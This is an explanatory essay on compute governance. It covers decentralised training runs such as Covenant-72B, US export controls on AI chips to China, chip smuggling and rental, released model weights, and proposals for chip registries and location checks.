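Covenant-72B appears to be the largest decentralised training run completed in public. It began in September 2025, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, and its developers announced the finished model in March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

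*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. At least 70 participants joined over the course of the run, and up to 20 contributed to each round. In a round, each trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then they spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

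The exchanges were short because participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold. They sent only the largest changes, coarsely rounded, and saved the rest to add to the next round. A validator tested a sample of contributions to see whether they improved the model, and penalised participants who seemed to be copying others.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized LLaMA-2-70B. It did worse on some other tests, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage (80.6% against 84.3%). Meta trained its model on nearly twice as much text. This is a good result for a method that many researchers doubted, but LLaMA 2 came out in 2023 and was far behind the best models by 2026.

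Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 140 times as much as Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, so even a regulator who knew every detail of the run would have had no reason to apply that presumption.

Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200s, which are high-end data-centre chips rather than home computer hardware, so the run depended on the same concentrated supply chain as other training runs. The network also had to advertise itself, because it recruited strangers. Participants coordinated through a public blockchain and exchanged their updates through storage provided by Cloudflare, a large American company that a government could contact.

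### How far the method could scale

Some later projects have trained models with more parameters. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports a mid-2026 run that trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 chips in five American data centres. The run stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of the text used for Covenant-72B, so it needed about 700 times less compute. Its design may matter more than its size, because each chip holds only part of the model, whereas each Covenant participant had to hold a complete copy. Cruz hopes that this will eventually let people contribute ordinary consumer machines.

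In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* covered plans for a far larger successor on Covenant's network. By August, the network had produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a model with 10 billion parameters. Participants competed to improve the current best version, and each winner's model became the starting point for the next challenge.

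Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier runs had recently grown about 5-fold a year. At those rates, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch thinks the technical obstacles can be overcome but is more doubtful that these networks can gather enough chips.

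Epoch estimates what volunteers might manage by looking at Folding@home, a project in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, the network could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly as many as training GPT-4 required. Kryś and colleagues caution against taking this total literally, because training a model is a very different kind of work. Epoch's more generous comparison is with Bitcoin, whose network has attracted about as much investment as a gigawatt data centre. A data centre of that size could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

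Epoch concludes from these comparisons that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The past year gives some support to the low end of this range. If networks were growing 20-fold a year, somebody should by now have completed a run nearly ten times the size of Covenant-72B, but nobody seems to have announced one.

These networks matter to regulators even if they stay behind the frontier. Epoch points out that a government watching only large data centres can't hope to regulate models small enough to be trained on these networks. That size limit will rise as the networks grow, and better algorithms will make the models below it more capable.

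### Which of the replies have held up

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues judged that massively decentralised training was technically infeasible at the time. They expected it to be very resource-intensive even if it became possible, but granted that governments might then need other tools. They also acknowledged that training methods that need less communication would make the relevant data centres harder to identify.

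Covenant-72B has weakened the judgement about feasibility. It is debatable whether 20 sites at a time count as "massively" decentralised, but two years after the paper came out, strangers were training a fairly large model together over the internet. The expectation about resources has held up much better, given the hardware each participant needed.

The same progress weakens one of the paper's proposals, which was to cap cluster size by physically limiting the connections between chips. Such a cap is less effective when distant groups of chips can train a model together while exchanging data only occasionally. Fast connections still matter within each group, and Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on those connections and on the speed of a chip's memory.

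Home computers are a harder problem for the 2024 paper because it exempts consumer hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025) defend this exemption in *Part III* of a series on building tamper-resistant compliance checks into AI chips. They acknowledge a lot of uncertainty about training across several data centres, but think it unlikely that anyone will ever be able to use large numbers of home computers to train models that are very powerful for their time.

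Nothing so far contradicts their claim. Epoch mentions a 7.5-billion-parameter model that the company Pluralis trained through a volunteer network, but that is tiny compared with a frontier model. Still, "ever" is a strong word given how quickly the 2024 judgement became outdated. The claim also covers only frontier models, so home computers might yet match an older model that was already dangerous.

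Kryś and colleagues add that spreading chips out doesn't reduce the number a developer needs. As with DeepSeek's methods, the largest companies can copy whatever works, and they can better afford the very fast memory that often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect chip controls to stay relevant for the foreseeable future.

Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could evade existing thresholds by splitting up their hardware, at some extra cost, but that chip registries combined with whistleblowing and inspections would restore much of the oversight.

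## US export controls, the spread of chips and the release of trained models

Chip registries have little use unless a government can also decide who gets the chips. The United States has tried to keep the best AI chips from China since October 2022, so its export controls are the main practical test of excludability.

### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 rules barred sales to China of chips above certain arithmetic and networking speeds. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned chips but exchanged data more slowly. The Commerce Department restricted those too in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than an H100 for running trained models, because it moves data in and out of memory quickly. Washington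 restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, and Beijing then limited imports of it.

The Trump administration soon loosened the controls further. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that it approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026 for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million. Far fewer seem to have arrived, and for much of 2026 China itself was keeping American chips out of its market. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that a senior official told Congress in July that H200 exports had so far been "minimal". James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, says the Chinese government was admitting the chips only case by case while domestic ones took over the market.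 Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 family in the third quarter, enough for tens of thousands of units, and has since stopped shipping them.

The Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers. Commerce considers the risk of diversion in these five countries "higher-than-normal",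 according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the 30% efficiency that the 2024 paper assumes, that many would take about 17 months to perform 10²⁵ operations.

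The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. On 23 November Commerce also put seven Southeast Asian companies on its export blacklist, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December. Rhodium treats withdrawal of the H200 licences as a possibility, so legal sales could still resume.

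### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk adds up four sources of compute to estimate how much Chinese companies can use. It counts in H100-equivalents, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one.

| Source | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
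| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague separately estimated the compute that China's models would need and reached almost the same total. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though ChinaTalk claims only to be within a factor of ten. Smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of the total.

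### Smuggled chips

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, extrapolated from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the compute in China and 3% of the world's.

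Epoch combined two estimates of the number of diverted chips. One starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say have left the legal supply chain, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each one sells. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about how much goes undetected. Epoch guesses that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips have been detected.

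China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds that smuggling could explain the difference.

These ranges cast doubt on the claim that compute is highly quantifiable. Chips are easy to count when their owners cooperate, but no public body keeps a record of AI chips like the one that nuclear inspectors keep of declared uranium. Enforcement has also been limited. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, had $55 million a year to enforce them. Prosecutors have since brought much larger cases, including one over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of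 chips.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley. A company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia or Japan. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese provider.

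Nobody knows how much US compute China rents through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, adds up the reported deals and gets about 670,000 H100-equivalents. Her upper bound is 9 million, which is her estimate of all the compute cloud companies have available to rent worldwide. She expects the true total to be near the lower figure.

ChinaTalk doubts that these chips are much use for large training runs, because of the signal delay between China and the data centres. This seems wrong, since the chips that have to exchange data constantly are in the same building, and the delay to Beijing hardly affects them. Carnegie also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

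Rented compute is still weak evidence against excludability, because the owner of a rented chip can cut the customer off. The November rule requires many owners to do so unless they get a licence. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who both co-wrote the 2024 paper, have argued in a piece for CNAS that America should rent chips to China rather than sell them. But a customer who has finished training a model can download the weights before the owner ends the contract.

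### Chinese chips

Huawei supplies more than three quarters of China's domestically made compute. By ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 77% of an H100's speed on paper, and the older 910B about a third. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well the chips and their software perform in practice. CNAS found public information on the training hardware of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025. Only two of them were trained on Chinese chips.

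According to CNAS, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had fabricated some of Huawei's supposedly home-made AI chips, and American officials were investigating how that happened. Part of China's apparent independence therefore came from the supply chain that the controls were meant to stop it from using.

China's own chip production could be the most important gap in the controls in the long run. Opponents of tight controls argue that the controls push China to make its own chips sooner, and Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 suggests that it wants to. Rhodium estimates that under strictly enforced US controls, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2030 if China's chip production grew slowly, but 5 times as much if it grew fast.

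### Gaming cards

The controls and the 2024 paper both concentrate on data-centre chips, but other chips can do AI work. Sastry and colleagues recount that the graphics processors that started the deep learning boom around 2012 came from technology built to draw images on a screen. A modern gaming card does much the same arithmetic as an AI chip, with less memory and slower connections to other chips. Critics can fairly ask how a government can control a product that shops sell to the public. Highly enriched uranium does not pose this difficulty, because no household product contains a useful amount of it.

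Sastry and colleagues reply by proposing to exempt consumer hardware, since data-centre AI chips are such a small share of production. They admit that the two kinds of chip may become harder to separate, and recommend periodically reviewing which chips the rules cover.

The exemption looks safe for now for training frontier models, because gaming cards are so hard to combine in large numbers, but less safe for running them. The 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 takes up about 16 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, and the best gaming cards have more memory than that. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that compute governance would probably become infeasible if algorithms improved enough for one consumer card to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

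### Released weights

The hard part of building a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material, and someone who steals a design still has to do that. Someone who downloads a model's weights can skip the equivalent step, because the training compute has already been used to produce them.

Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of only a few can run it. The best openly released models take up around a terabyte, so one server with eight H200s has just enough memory to hold one. Satellites would not detect such a server, and it is far below the November rule's limit of roughly 760 H100s.

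Sastry and colleagues answer that developers should secure their weights against theft and that governments should make rules for dangerous models before anyone releases them. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to certain model weights, but the Trump administration never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

Better security and earlier rules can prevent a release, but they can't recover weights that are already public. Even if a model stays private, a government that later wants it deleted may not be able to confirm that it is gone. Training a large model creates many copies and saved versions across thousands of chips, and Barnett points out that a developer who wanted to keep one secretly would be very well placed to do so. He calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Nuclear inspectors can watch a state dilute its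 enriched uranium until it is useless in a bomb and measure what is left, but nobody can verify in the same way that every copy of a file has been deleted.

A shortage of chips still limits large-scale use of a released model, but it hardly hinders someone who needs only a few good answers about a pathogen.

### How much a leaky control is worth

The paper had already warned of such leaks, listing "diversion, evasion, circumvention, and decoupling" among the risks of compute governance. The usual defence of the controls is that they can leak badly and still leave a large gap between American and Chinese compute, and the figures support this. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google alone has the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, nearly twice what ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese companies can access by any route. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China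 visit* reports that compute shortages are slowing Chinese developers.

Rhodium estimates that ending smuggling, closing off rented compute and withdrawing the H200 licences would leave the United States with 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, compared with 6 times otherwise. If Washington instead let Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the US lead would shrink to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. These scenarios rest on uncertain numbers, but they suggest that policy still makes a large difference, which is what the paper means by excludability.

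The ratio between the two countries' compute is less comforting to anyone worried about a particular dangerous capability. CNAS mentions one smuggler's order for 2,400 H100s. At 30% efficiency, those chips could perform in about two months as many operations as went into training DeepSeek's R1. The order was a tiny share of the world's compute and would hardly change that ratio, but it was enough to train what was a leading model in early 2025.

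### Registries and location checks

Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry of AI chips, which would record who owns each one. It would need little more technology than serial numbers and a database. CNAS thinks BIS could start part of it under its existing powers by requiring companies to report every export, re-export and change of ownership. But a registry relies on honest reports, and it would begin with hundreds of thousands of chips already missing.

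Location checks are meant to catch dishonest owners. In a common design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could use this to confirm that a chip sold to a Malaysian company had not gone to mainland China. Investigators could at least start with any chip that stopped replying.

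CNAS wanted chip designers to add location checks through software and wanted BIS to make regular proof of location a condition of export licences. Barnett wants stricter checks that are always on, resist tampering and stop the chip from working if it can't prove where it is. He proposes this for the next generation of chips, so it wouldn't affect those that smugglers have already moved.

Tools that would show what a chip is doing are further off. Barnett says the work is at an early stage and has to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations before the tools could withstand attacks by a state. So a government could begin a basic registry soon and software location checks not long after, but a treaty that depended on chips reporting what they are doing would have to wait for these tools.

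### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to undo. He has in mind an international ban on training above a compute threshold, a much more demanding goal than keeping America ahead of China.

| How reversible | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods and heavier use of inference; developing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can operate without people |
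| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; distributed training; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; lack of deterrence |

Losing track of chips is in the middle group, although Barnett writes elsewhere that very wide proliferation might be "effectively irreversible". But police can seize chips, which also wear out and fall behind newer ones. Barnett thinks it is considerably easier to track new chips as they leave a few factories than to find those already sold, so he recommends keeping chip-making equipment away from countries unlikely to accept inspections.

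The ranking is one researcher's judgement, but it makes sense that released weights and better algorithms are in the worst group, since both are information that anyone can copy. Barnett adds that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or knows before training a model what it will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to act before they have clear evidence that they are running out of time.
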